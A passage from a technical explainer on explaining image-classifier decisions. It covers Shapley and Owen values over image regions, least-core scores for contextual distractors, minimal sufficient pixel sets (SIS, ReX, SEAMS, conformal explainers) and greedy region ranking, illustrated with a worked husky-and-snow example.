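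Exact calculation is feasible only when there are few regions, because the number of combinations doubles with each added region. A 7 by 7 grid has about 563 trillion combinations. In practice, researchers use sampling. A common procedure draws 100 random orders, reveals the regions in each order, and averages the change in the model's output as each region appears. This takes about 6,400 model runs for an 8 by 8 grid.

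### How the choice of regions shapes the answer

Changing the regions changes the Shapley values even when the classifier and the photograph stay the same. If a segmentation treats the husky's head and body as one region, there are two players and two orders, and the snow scores ½(0.3) + ½(−0.1) = 0.1 instead of 0.133. If a segmentation merges the pale fur of the body with the snow, the merged region scores 0.35, but the separate scores of body and snow add up to 0.317.

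A fixed grid doesn't depend on the image's content, but its squares cut across objects. Superpixels follow colour edges, which may not be the edges of objects. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, give the example of a basketball player's jersey that the segmentation split in two. If either half is enough for the network to recognise a jersey, masking one half at a time will make both look unimportant. Li and colleagues therefore segment each image at three sizes.

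*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) computes Shapley values for regions outlined by Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline objects. These regions usually match what a person would name. To avoid running the classifier on every sampled combination of regions, the method trains a small substitute model for each image. The substitute takes a list of the visible regions and predicts the features that the classifier would compute just before its final layer. The classifier's own final layer then turns these features into class scores. The substitute learns from examples produced by the classifier, then evaluates the 50,000 samples used to estimate the Shapley values.

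The explanation shown to the user is the set of regions with the largest total Shapley value. Because the scores are added together, any region with a positive score increases the total, however small the score. The scores describe the substitute model, so they are faithful to the classifier only as far as the substitute imitates it. Sun and colleagues recognise this danger in substitute models generally and argue that sharing the final layer reduces it.

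The fill remains a problem even when the regions have better outlines. *LCE* (2024) applied a similar method to ultrasound images of tumours and found that black masking patches looked much like benign tumours. The classifier gave an all-black image a 96 per cent probability of being benign. If the target score is that probability, efficiency requires the Shapley values of all the regions in any scan to add up to at most 0.04, even when the scan clearly shows a benign tumour. A vision transformer can avoid using a fill by excluding patches from its attention calculation, but a convolutional network cannot.

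### ShapBPT: a tree that follows the picture

All these methods choose the regions before they know which parts of the image matter. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build a tree of possible regions instead and divide them further only where it seems worthwhile. The tree grows from the bottom up. Each pixel begins as a region of its own, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions whose union has the smallest value of

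(squared colour range) × area × √perimeter.

Small, uniform and compact regions therefore merge first. Merging continues until the whole image is one region, and each merge can later be reversed to split a region in two.

The scores come from the Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value for players who belong to teams. Suppose region T splits into T₁, which contains pixel i, and T₂. Let Q be the part of the image outside T that is currently visible. The score is

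Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁).

The algorithm averages over the cases where the other half is visible and where it is masked. Once it stops splitting T, every pixel in T receives an equal share of v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q). Any region in a separate branch of the tree is either entirely visible or entirely masked, so the algorithm skips most combinations.

In the husky photograph, a tree that first separates the dog from the snow and then the head from the body gives 0.5 to the head, 0.2 to the body and 0.1 to the snow. A tree that first separates the head from everything else gives the same regions 0.45, 0.2 and 0.15. The scores sum to 0.8 in both cases, but the shape of the tree affects how that total is divided.

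Splitting every branch to the same depth d takes a number of runs proportional to 4ᵈ. By Rashid and colleagues' recurrence, five levels produce 32 regions and take 682 runs, and six levels take 2,730. Exact Shapley values for 32 regions would take more than four billion runs. To reduce the number of runs, the method works within a fixed limit of 100, 500 or 1,000. According to the main text, it always splits the region with the highest total score next, but the pseudocode in the appendix orders regions by their weight in the average, which favours large regions near the top of the tree.

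Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with LIME, several gradient-based methods and a version of SHAP, a widely used Shapley package, that divides the image by repeatedly halving rectangles. Across seven experiments, including classification, object detection and finding defects in hazelnuts, ShapBPT generally scored better on insertion and deletion curves and on overlap with object outlines. The insertion and deletion results were more mixed in individual experiments. For example, on 574 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, the rectangle-based SHAP had a slightly better insertion area, while ShapBPT had a better deletion area.

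The overlap scores are harder to interpret because a map built from regions that follow colour edges tends to outline an object whether or not the classifier uses that outline. Removing colour from the merging rule reduced the best overlap by 24.4 per cent. One experiment avoids this problem by using an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct answer is known. ShapBPT beat the rectangles at every budget in that experiment, but the model has no joint effects between regions, which makes it an easy case for the approximation.

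In a preference study, 20 graduate students ranked four maps for each of four images by helpfulness. ShapBPT came first in 51 per cent of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM in 33 per cent, LIME in 10 per cent and the rectangles in 6 per cent. ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles was clear, but its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME were not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.079 and 0.092). The participants liked how crisp its maps looked. Their rankings are evidence of how plausible the maps seem to people, not of how faithfully they reflect the classifier's reasoning.

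### Interactions between regions

Two regions can reinforce or duplicate each other, which separate scores don't show. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) measures this with an interaction, which is the Shapley value of the two regions treated as a single player, minus the Shapley value of each region when the other is permanently masked. For the husky's head and the snow, the interaction is 0.65 − 0.65 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the two are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. The interaction of the head and body is zero because they reinforce each other when the snow is hidden and duplicate each other by the same amount when it is visible.

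Interactions between regions matter when choosing the best group. The husky's regions rank head, snow, body by their individual scores, but the head and snow together reach only 0.7, while the head and body reach 0.9. Sumiyasu and colleagues build the group step by step, each time adding the region that raises the group's score the most. They prove that this is equivalent to picking the region with the largest sum of its own contribution and its interaction with the regions already chosen. With 196 patches, the method takes at most 19,306 runs of the classifier.

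They tested it on 1,000 images that a small vision transformer classified correctly. With 4 per cent of each image visible, the network was right 90 per cent of the time if their method chose the patches. It was right 25 per cent of the time with patches ranked by approximate Shapley values, 4 per cent with attention rollout and 2 per cent with Grad-CAM. When a similar procedure chose a tenth of the image to hide, accuracy fell to 16 per cent, compared with a fall to about 79 per cent when Grad-CAM or attention rollout chose the tenth.

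These gaps are large, but the comparison favors the method of Sumiyasu and colleagues, which searches directly for patches that do well on the test and makes separate rankings for insertion and deletion. The other methods use one ranking for both. Still, the results show that the patches with the highest individual scores can do poorly as a group. In the insertion test, the chosen patches often included background such as the sea around a duck, while the deletion ranking concentrated on the duck.

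### When averaging hides harm

The snow in the husky photograph lowers the final score by 0.1 yet receives a positive Shapley value. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, study such regions and call them contextual distractors. A region is a contextual distractor if adding it to the otherwise complete image lowers the target score by at least γ, whether or not the predicted class changes. The same region may still raise the score when little else is visible.

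They compare the Shapley value with the least core, another rule from cooperative game theory. It is based on stability: no group of players should receive less than it could earn alone. In the husky photograph this is impossible. The head and body earn 0.9 without the snow, which is already more than the 0.8 available to all three, and the snow earns 0.3 without them. The least core therefore allows every group to fall short by the same slack ε, and makes ε as small as possible:

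minimise ε, subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(T) ≥ v(T) − ε for every set T,

where x(T) is the total score assigned to the regions in T. This is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear.

For the husky, the snow must receive at least 0.3 − ε. The head and body together must receive at least 0.9 − ε, which leaves at most ε − 0.1 for the snow. Both conditions can hold only if ε is at least 0.2. All the other constraints can also be met at ε = 0.2, where the snow receives exactly 0.1. This score is still positive, but lower than the snow's Shapley value of 0.133.

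The same reasoning proves a general bound. Let r be the change in score when D joins the complete rest of the image, so that r is −γ or lower for a distractor. The rest must receive at least what it earns alone, minus the slack, and so D can receive at most r + ε. If φ is the Shapley value of D treated as one player, then

φ − x(D) ≥ φ − r − ε.

For the snow, the right-hand side is 0.133 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.033, which equals the difference between the two scores. The theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues also covers other averages over contexts. It assumes that D's average effect never rises as more of the image becomes visible, as with the snow, whose effect goes from 0.3 to 0.2 to −0.1. The theorem guarantees a gap only when the slack ε is less than φ − r. If ε is larger, the bound is negative and the least core may give the distractor more credit than the Shapley value does.

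To test this on a trained network, Nagarajan and colleagues made a red marker a spurious cue for dogs by adding it to every dog image in a three-class dataset, 30 per cent of the cat images and none of the bird images. For each network, they then selected 100 correctly classified cat images in which the marker raised the cat logit when the visible evidence for a cat was weak and lowered it when the evidence was strong. On ResNet50, the marker changed the cat logit by an average of +0.351 when the evidence was weak and −0.373 when it was strong. Patches covered by the marker received an average Shapley value of 0.220 and a least-core score of 0.041. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the Shapley value was 0.419 and the least-core score was −0.221, so the two methods disagreed on the sign.

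An average can also give large contexts more weight. When the researchers raised the chance that each of the other patches was visible from 0.2 to 0.8, the marker's average lead over its least-core score on ResNet50 fell from 0.457 to −0.145. But Nagarajan and colleagues point out that an average over only nearly complete images would miss the contexts in which the marker helps.

They found the same pattern in ordinary photographs from Salient ImageNet, a collection with annotations of features outside the main object. In a picture of a stove, the stove logit was 9.00 with most of the surroundings visible and the fire hidden, and revealing the fire lowered it to 7.80. Both methods still gave the fire positive credit, though the least core gave it less (0.85) than the Shapley value did (3.60). A flag on a flagpole lowered the logit from 9.87 to 7.05 and also received positive scores, 1.77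 under the least core and 3.76 under the Shapley value.

The full comparison covered 354 cases for ResNet50 and 108 for ViT-B/16. Nagarajan and colleagues kept only regions that helped the prediction in weak contexts and hurt it in strong ones. The Shapley value was higher than the least-core score in 82.5 per cent of the ResNet50 cases and 80.6 per cent of the ViT-B/16 cases. In 200 control regions per network, which affected the prediction without this change of sign, it was higher in only 33.1 and 40.5 per cent respectively. This supports the idea that a large gap can indicate a contextual distractor, but because the cases were selected for this pattern, the figures do not measure how common distractors are. If someone already suspects a region, masking it in the full image reveals the harm in one extra run.

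The least core also takes a lot of computation, since it has a constraint for every combination of regions. The researchers divided each photograph into 49 patches, so they used a random sample of constraints in which each patch was visible with probability ½. The proof relies on the constraint for the complete image without D, and each random draw has about a one in 563 trillion chance of selecting it. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the gaps measured in these experiments. In *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) found that sampling can make harmful players harder to identify even when it still identifies the useful ones well.

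The least core may also contain more than one solution. In the husky photograph, it fixes the snow at 0.1 but allows the head anything from 0.4 to 0.5, with the body receiving the rest. Kera and colleagues constructed a game with four useful players, worth 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two identical distractors. Each distractor adds 5, but if either is present, the four useful players lose a bonus of 60 that they otherwise earn together. The Shapley value gives each distractor +3. A standard solver for the linear program gave one distractor +5 and the other −25, although the two are identical. Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares gives both −10, but it also gives all four useful players 17.5, which hides the differences between them.

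Another choice, the nucleolus, minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on. It also gives both distractors −10 and ranks the useful players correctly, with scores of 13.5, 15.5, 19.5 and 21.5. Kera and colleagues approximate it with a smooth formula that has a single solution and is faster to solve, but in its exact form the formula still contains a term for nearly every subset of regions.

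## The smallest set of pixels that preserves a prediction

A map of scores ranks the regions of an image, but it does not show how many of the top regions are needed for the classifier's prediction. Some methods instead return a set of pixels or regions that is enough to preserve the prediction when a fill covers the rest of the image. A user can check this set by running the classifier once on the masked image.

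### What counts as minimal

A set T is sufficient if its score v(T) is at least a chosen threshold τ. The whole image is usually sufficient, so the useful sets are the minimal ones, which contain no smaller sufficient set. In the husky photograph, with a threshold of 0.7, the sufficient sets are the head and body (0.9), the head and snow (0.7) and the whole photo (0.8). Both pairs are minimal because no region reaches 0.7 alone.

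A minimal set is not always the smallest one. At a threshold of 0.45, the body and snow form a minimal set, but the head alone is smaller and also sufficient. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls a set like the body and snow "subset-minimal" and the smallest sufficient set "cardinally-minimal".

Logicians use a stricter definition, in which a set of features is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. *MiSS* (2026), which explains classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, notes that nobody can establish this by querying a model alone, because there are infinitely many possible fills. Its own guarantee therefore holds only for one division into regions, one fill and one threshold. *MiSS* also assumes that a sufficient set stays sufficient when regions are added. The husky photograph violates this assumption at a threshold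 of 0.85, where the head and body pass but the whole photo fails.

### Sufficient Input Subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, find minimal sets by working backward from the whole image. Their algorithm, Sufficient Input Subsets, tries masking each visible region in turn and then masks the one whose absence leaves the highest score. It repeats this until nothing is visible. For the husky, the steps are:

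| Still visible | Score without head | Score without body | Score without snow | Masked next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, snow | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Snow |
| Head, body | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | Body |
| Head | 0 | – | – | Head |

The algorithm then restores the regions in reverse order until the score reaches τ. At τ = 0.7, the head alone scores 0.6 and adding the body raises the score to 0.9, so the algorithm returns the head and body. Carter and colleagues prefer removing regions first to building up a set from nothing, because each score during removal includes the joint effects of all the regions still visible.

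Continuing to mask regions after the score has fallen below 0.7 may still lead to a smaller sufficient set, because masking a region can raise the score again, as masking the snow did.

The returned set is minimal only in the sense that masking any one of its regions takes the score below τ. When the algorithm reduced the head and body to one region, the better option scored only 0.6. The proof does not rule out a sufficient set with at least two fewer regions.

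To find further explanations, the algorithm masks the set it has found and searches the rest of the image, stopping when the remaining pixels score below τ. With τ = 0.7, only the snow is left after the first search, and it scores 0.3, so there is one explanation. With τ = 0.45, the algorithm first returns the head, then the body and snow together.

At a threshold of 0.7, the search misses another minimal sufficient set, the head and snow, because it has already used the head in the set with the body. Someone who sees only the head and body may conclude that the snow is irrelevant, even though the snow can replace the body without changing the decision. Carter and colleagues require the sets to be disjoint to keep the search manageable and the list short.

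The algorithm returns nothing if the whole image scores below τ, or if an image made only of the fill scores τ or higher. For example, the ultrasound classifier gave an all-black image a 96 per cent chance of being benign, so with a black fill and a threshold of 0.9, the prediction "benign" requires no pixels from the original image. Carter and colleagues fill with each feature's average value, having found that zeros affected predictions more.

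For p regions, one backward pass takes p(p + 1)/2 runs of the classifier. If each pixel is a region, that is 307,720 runs for a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit and about 1.26 billion for a 224 by 224 photograph.

Carter and colleagues applied the algorithm to two digit classifiers with similar accuracy, using a threshold of 0.7. For the digit 4, the convolutional network's sets were mostly short, connected strokes, while those of a simpler, fully connected network were spread over the whole digit. A set sufficient for one network was typically insufficient for the other. Researchers later found sufficient sets in photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that were meaningless to people.

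### Several explanations for one prediction

In the husky photograph, either pair of regions is enough at 0.7, and the two pairs are equally valid explanations. Larger images can have far more. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, prove that an image with n pixels can have as many minimal sufficient sets as there are ways to choose half of the pixels, rounding down if n is odd. Their example is a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. If the whole image is green, any half of the pixels is enough. Even for a 7 by 7 grid of patches, the maximum is about 63 trillion sets, so every method has to select which explanations to show.

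A structured attention graph shows a few of these minimal sets together with their subsets. To build one, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divide the image into 49 patches and look for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90 per cent of the classifier's original confidence. They use beam search, which adds one patch at a time to several promising sets and keeps the sets with the highest scores. They then pick three of the resulting sets that overlap as little as possible.

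The graph starts from each chosen set. Arrows lead from it to the sets left after deleting one patch. Each set is labelled with its score, and a branch stops once the score falls below 40 per cent. For the husky at a threshold of 0.7, the graph would start from the head and body (0.9) and from the head and snow (0.7). Arrows from both would lead to the head alone (0.6), showing that the two explanations share the head but differ in whether the body or the snow supports it.

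On the network VGG, about 80 per cent of ImageNet validation images had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, with ten patches covering about a fifth of the image. Ten patches chosen by Grad-CAM were sufficient for about 50 per cent of images. Shitole and colleagues also report an average of about two non-overlapping sets per image, which is hard to reconcile with their breakdown, in which 79 per cent of images had one set and 15 per cent had two.

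ReX builds its explanations from a definition of causal responsibility. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) allows each pixel two values, its original value and the fill. A set of pixels is a cause of the prediction if masking the whole set changes the prediction but masking only part of it does not. A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest cause that contains it.

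Suppose the husky prediction holds whenever the score is at least 0.7. Masking the head lowers the score to 0.5, so the head is a cause by itself and has responsibility 1. Masking only the body or only the snow leaves the prediction in place, but masking both lowers the score to 0.6, so the body and snow have responsibility ½ each. Unlike Sufficient Input Subsets, this measure shows that the snow can support the prediction in place of the body.

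Computing responsibility exactly is intractable for real images, so ReX approximates it. It splits the image into four random parts, tests every combination of visible parts, and further splits the parts in the successful combinations. It repeats this for 20 rounds with different starting splits to build a map of approximate responsibility. It then reveals pixels from most to least responsible until the classifier gives the original class. The resulting set is certain to preserve the prediction with the chosen fill, but it is only approximately minimal.

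A companion tool, MULTEX, looks for other explanations on the same map. It places a circular "searchlight" on the image at random and shows the classifier only the pixels inside it. If the class is wrong, MULTEX enlarges the circle, and if that fails, it moves the circle toward areas of higher responsibility. Once the class is right, it removes the unnecessary pixels. In one photograph that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket", two of the sets MULTEX found included part of the racket, with confidences of about 0.23. Another consisted of part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25, a flaw that a single explanation showing the racket would have hidden.

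The number of explanations an image has depends heavily on the definition of sufficiency. Chockler and colleagues tested 3,923 ImageNet images on ResNet50 and allowed no overlap between sets of pixels. MULTEX found more than one sufficient set for 92 per cent of images when a set had to keep only the top class, and for 48 per cent when it also had to keep 90 per cent of the original confidence. Structured attention graphs, which require only the 90 per cent confidence, found more than one for 30 per cent of images.

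Neither criterion is clearly right. If the confidence threshold is very low, almost any set of patches passes. When Chockler and colleagues lowered it to 0.01, the class being explained was the top prediction for only 2 per cent of the sets behind the attention graphs. But a class can also be the top prediction with very little confidence, as with the washbasin patch that kept its label at 0.04. The type of image also matters. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) reports that multiple explanations did not occur in its datasets.

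The size of the sets also varies between networks. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet images. The average set covered 5 per cent of the image for one large ConvNeXt network and 25 per cent for an Inception network. For every classifier, the sets were larger when the prediction was wrong.

A small set suggests that the network relies on a few details, but it may also mean that the network is robust to images that are mostly fill. Kelly and colleagues consider set size a good indicator of this robustness, so the two explanations are hard to separate. They also doubt that very small sets always make sense to people. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) instead searches for a minimal set of "concepts", which are features inside the network, and then projects them onto the image as a heatmap.

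### Optimising a mask

Searching over sets is slow because each pixel is either visible or hidden. If the mask can also take values in between, the derivative of the target score shows how to improve all its pixels at once. Fong and Vedaldi introduced this approach in 2017 under the name "meaningful perturbations". In its deletion form, the aim is to destroy the prediction while hiding as little as possible:

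minimise f(x with m hidden) + λ × (area of m).

The weight λ sets the penalty for hiding more of the image. Żołna and colleagues describe such methods as looking for the mask that most confuses the classifier, with a penalty on the mask's size or roughness.

The choice of λ can change which regions the best mask covers. Suppose each hidden region of the husky photograph adds 0.25 to the total. Hiding nothing gives a total of 0.8, hiding the head gives 0.75, hiding the head and snow gives 0.7, and hiding everything gives 0.75. The best mask therefore covers the head and snow. If each hidden region adds 0.15 instead, the best mask covers the whole photo, and if each adds 0.35, it covers nothing.

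The example also shows why deletion masks, which measure necessity, do not reveal sufficient sets. The best pair to hide is the head and snow, but the best pair to keep is the head and body. Carter and colleagues add that deletion can produce adversarial artefacts, masks that fool the network with odd patterns instead of removing its evidence. Żołna and colleagues also saw this, and noted that a mask may merely change the prediction from one breed of dog to another.

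Extremal perturbations, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced in 2019, remove the need to choose λ. The user fixes the area of the mask, and the optimiser finds the smooth mask of that area that keeps the target score highest. Repeating this for larger areas shows how much of the image it takes to preserve the prediction. If the three regions of the husky photo are equal in size, the best third to keep is the head, which scores 0.6, and the best two thirds are the head and body, which score 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 therefore requires two thirds of the photo.

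### SEAMS

Trędowicz and colleagues let the optimiser choose the area as well. Their method, SEAMS, published in July 2026, gives each pixel an unrestricted number ℓ and converts these numbers into a mask:

u = log(1 + exp(ℓ)), M = clip(α × u / mean(u), 0, 1).

The first step makes every value positive. The second scales the values so that they average α, the budget, then caps them at 1. Raising u for one pixel therefore lowers the mask values of the others. With four pixels and a budget of 0.25, equal values of u give each pixel a mask value of 0.25. If one pixel has u = 17 and the others have u = 1, its mask value becomes 0.85 and each of the others becomes 0.05. This tradeoff pushes most of the mask toward 0 or 1 without a separate rule.

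SEAMS fills the hidden parts using two altered copies of the same photograph. One is a distractor, which the program rotates, distorts and recolours so heavily that the network should represent it differently. The other is a strong blur. The image given to the network is

x̃ = M × x + D × distractor + B × blur, with D = min(1 − M, α) and B = 1 − M − D.

The optimiser then adjusts ℓ and α to minimise

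average of ‖g(A(x̃)) − g(x)‖² + 2α,

where g is the output to preserve and A is a random mild change, such as a crop or a small rotation. The output can be a class probability or the network's internal representation of the image. The first term keeps the output close to its original value, and the second penalises a large budget.

This loss has no threshold, and it penalises a score above the original as much as one equally far below it. The husky's original score is 0.8, so the head and body, which score 0.9, and the head and snow, which score 0.7, both have a squared error of 0.01. If the two pairs had the same area, SEAMS would rank them equally.

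In the main test of sufficiency, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent of pixels and replaced each of the others with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the mean probability of the target class was 74.2 per cent with SEAMS, 56.4 per cent with DAVE, the next best method, and 23.7 per cent with extremal perturbations. When they kept 20 per cent of pixels, SEAMS had a smaller lead, with 80.2 per cent compared with 75.3 per cent for integrated gradients, the next best method.

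However, this type of fill gives scattered pixels an advantage, because it can reconstruct much of the picture from pixels spread evenly across it. On a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, keeping a random 10 per cent of pixels gave a mean probability of 51.6 per cent, not far below the 58.8 per cent for SEAMS. A solid box in the centre gave only 13.5 per cent. Extremal perturbations produce smooth, connected masks, so this bias may partly explain their low result.

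SEAMS masks are also weaker evidence that the selected pixels are necessary for a prediction. When the researchers tested ViT-B/16 by removing the highest-ranked pixels first, the probability fell more with the rankings from three other methods. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, for example, SEAMS can preserve the prediction with only some of the fruit, but if that fruit is hidden, the remaining strawberries could still support the same prediction.

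Repeating the optimisation with different random seeds gave similar masks for the class probability on ViT-S/16, with a correlation of 0.84. Masks for ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny had a correlation of only 0.27. This gap is too large to be optimisation noise, and it is the evidence for the finding that different architectures often need different regions. However, the agreement between seeds does not show that each network has only one sufficient set. Every run starts from the same uniform mask and differs only in the random distractors, blurs and image changes, so all the runs may converge on the same one of several sufficient sets.

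Trędowicz and colleagues stress that their masks are sufficient only together with the fill used during optimisation. On ten images, the mean class probability was 0.934 with a blurred fill and 0.682 with a grey one. For a picture of a coucal (a bird), it fell from 1.00 to 0.26, so part of the evidence for the coucal came from the blurred surroundings, which the mask marks as unnecessary. The distractor does little to prevent this dependence by the end of the optimisation, because the average final budget for class probabilities on ViT-S/16 was 0.017, and at that budget the formula for D makes a fully hidden pixel more than 98 per cent blur.

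The other limitation is speed. In the main comparison, SEAMS took about 49 seconds per image, against about 1 second for DAVE. A shorter optimisation may be enough, though. On 100 images, 50 steps took 4.9 seconds and kept a probability of 79.6 per cent with a tenth of the pixels, compared with 73.1 per cent for the full 500 steps. Longer runs produce sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels and so do worse when the test keeps a fixed 10 per cent.

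### Sets with a stated chance of being sufficient

Another way to get a sufficient set is to keep every pixel that scores above some cut-off in an ordinary saliency map. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) choose the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past cases to control how often a method fails on new ones.

They start with a set of calibration images, each with a saliency map, and find the highest cut-off for each image at which the remaining pixels still give the original class. If a score of 0.7 counts as keeping the class, the husky's Shapley values of 0.483, 0.183 and 0.133 give a cut-off of 0.183, which keeps the head and body. To aim for 95 per cent reliability, they choose a single cut-off no higher than those of about 95 per cent of the calibration images. They can then select the pixels to keep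 in a new image using only its saliency map and this cut-off.

If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, about 95 per cent of them will have an individual cut-off at or above the common one. For these images, the common cut-off keeps a sufficient set of pixels. But the full set of kept pixels may not be sufficient, because the extra ones may change the prediction, as they did in the ladybug photograph. Alkhatib and Lowry tacitly assume in their proof that this never happens.

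Their measurements suggest that this happens often. On pictures of dogs and cats, they applied a pixel-by-pixel cut-off to maps from GradientSHAP, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values. The kept pixels covered 88 per cent of the image on average but preserved the class in only 78.7 per cent of cases, instead of the intended 95. With 9,312 test images, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Keeping or hiding whole superpixels raised the figure to 95.0 per cent, perhaps because it avoids filling the picture with small holes.

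A method can also reach the target by keeping nearly the whole image. On a dataset of ten kinds of animals, the superpixel version kept an average of 94 per cent of the image when it used maps from KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a simple model to each prediction. With FastSHAP, which trains a network to estimate them, it kept 24 per cent and preserved the class in 93 per cent of cases. Raising the target from 95 to 99 per cent roughly doubled the FastSHAP sets, to 49 per cent of the image.

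Even if the assumption held, the 95 per cent would be an average over images, so the method could fail much more often for one class or type of photograph. The guarantee would also apply only to the fill used in calibration, and only to whether the top class stays the same, so a large drop in that class's confidence would not count as a failure. For a single image, running the classifier on the kept pixels is more informative than the guarantee, because it shows whether those pixels preserve the prediction with that fill.

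## Ranking regions by searching over subsets

A sufficient set shows which regions are enough to reach one threshold. To see how the evidence for a prediction builds up, a user needs the regions in order. Ideally, every prefix of that order (the first region, the first two, and so on) is strong evidence for the prediction relative to its size.

Sorting regions by Shapley value or Grad-CAM score gives an order, but it doesn't account for how well the classifier predicts from the top regions together. Search methods build the order by running the classifier on candidate sets of regions. They can't try every order, since fifty regions have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders.

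### An objective with two halves

Most of these methods want a set of regions to support the prediction when nothing else is visible, and the prediction to suffer when the set is masked. With equal weights, the objective for a set X is

F(X) = ½ v(X) + ½ [1 − v(N \ X)],

where v is the target score and N is the set of all regions. The first half measures sufficiency and the second necessity. For the husky photograph, the values are:

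| Set | Score with only the set visible | Score with the set masked | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| H | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| S | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| H and B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| H and S | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| B and S | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| H, B and S | 0.8 | 0 | 0.90 |

A greedy search starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the region that raises F the most. Here it adds the head, then the body, then the snow. Revealing the snow lowers the husky score, but F still rises from 0.80 to 0.90 because masking the snow along with the dog removes the last 0.3 of that score. So the order doesn't show that the snow hurts this prediction.

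With n regions, the search tests n candidates for first place, n − 1 for second place and so on. Each candidate takes two runs of the classifier, one with the set visible and one with it masked, so the total is n(n + 1) runs, or 2,550 for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100.

### LIMA on faces and birds

*Less Is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a greedy ranking method that later papers call LIMA. It divides the image into a grid and sorts the squares by their scores on an ordinary saliency map. For the bird photographs, the grid has 100 squares. The top four form the first region, the next four form the second, and so on up to 25 regions. The squares in a region need not touch. Masked areas are filled with black.

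LIMA's objective is the sum of four scores. Two of them are versions of sufficiency and necessity that use the network's internal features instead of a probability. The consistency score, the version of sufficiency, is the cosine similarity between the features of the visible regions and a target vector. This similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. For birds, the target is the final layer's weights for the species, and for faces it is the features of the complete image. The collaboration score, the version of necessity, is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the target and the features of the image with the selected regions masked.

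The confidence score comes from a second network, which estimates how much evidence it has for each class. If there are K classes and the evidence for class c is e_c, the score is

1 − K / Σ (e_c + 1).

For 200 bird species, total evidence of 800 gives a confidence of 0.8, and no evidence gives 0. This score is meant to keep the selected regions close to the images the network was trained on. The effectiveness score is higher when the selected regions are more varied. It adds up the distance in feature space from each selected region to the most similar other selected region.

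Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on 2,000 photographs from each of two face collections, Celeb-A and VGG-Face2, and 600 photographs of birds. Their strongest starting map came from HSIC-Attribution, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the network's output. With this map, the search raised the insertion area on birds from 0.684 to 0.726 and lowered the deletion area from 0.065 to 0.061. Both areas barely changed on VGG-Face2. On Celeb-A, the insertion area rose only from 0.569 to 0.575, but the deletion area fell from 0.115 to 0.105. Grad-CAM was a weaker starting map for faces, and the search improved it more on Celeb-A, raising the insertion area from 0.372 to 0.493.

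Much of LIMA's performance depends on the starting map. When the search ranked 49 plain squares of the bird photographs without one, the insertion area was 0.690, but the deletion area was 0.106, clearly worse than with the HSIC map by itself. Of the four scores, effectiveness mattered much more on faces than on birds. On Celeb-A, effectiveness alone gave an insertion area of 0.562, close to the 0.575 for all four scores, while the other three gave 0.262. Effectiveness doesn't refer to the target, so on faces the search mostly picked varied regions from a list produced by another method. On birds, the other three scores did almost as well as all four.

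The search can also help diagnose errors. Chen and colleagues took 400 misclassified bird photographs, made the true species the target and searched for regions that supported it. As regions are revealed in the resulting order, the probability of the true species can rise to a peak before the remaining regions lower it. They attribute the error to the regions still masked at the peak, which in their opening example are background. The average peak probability was 0.451 when the search started from the HSIC map, compared with 0.249 when regions were revealed in that map's own order.

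The peak is the best result over all prefixes, so finer grids give the search more chances to find a high value. Going from 25 to 144 plain squares raised the average peak from 0.451 to 0.547 but lowered the insertion area from 0.171 to 0.125. The regions masked at the peak may include harmless background as well as whatever misled the network.

In 2025, Chen and several of the same colleagues extended greedy search to object detectors with a method called Visual Precision Search. A detector predicts an object's class and the position of a box around it, so the target score can cover both.

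### The disputed guarantee

Chen and colleagues claim that, for any k, the first k regions chosen by greedy search reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the highest objective value that any k regions could reach. This guarantee comes from a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, which has two conditions. Adding a region must never lower the objective, and the objective must be submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns, so a region adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it.

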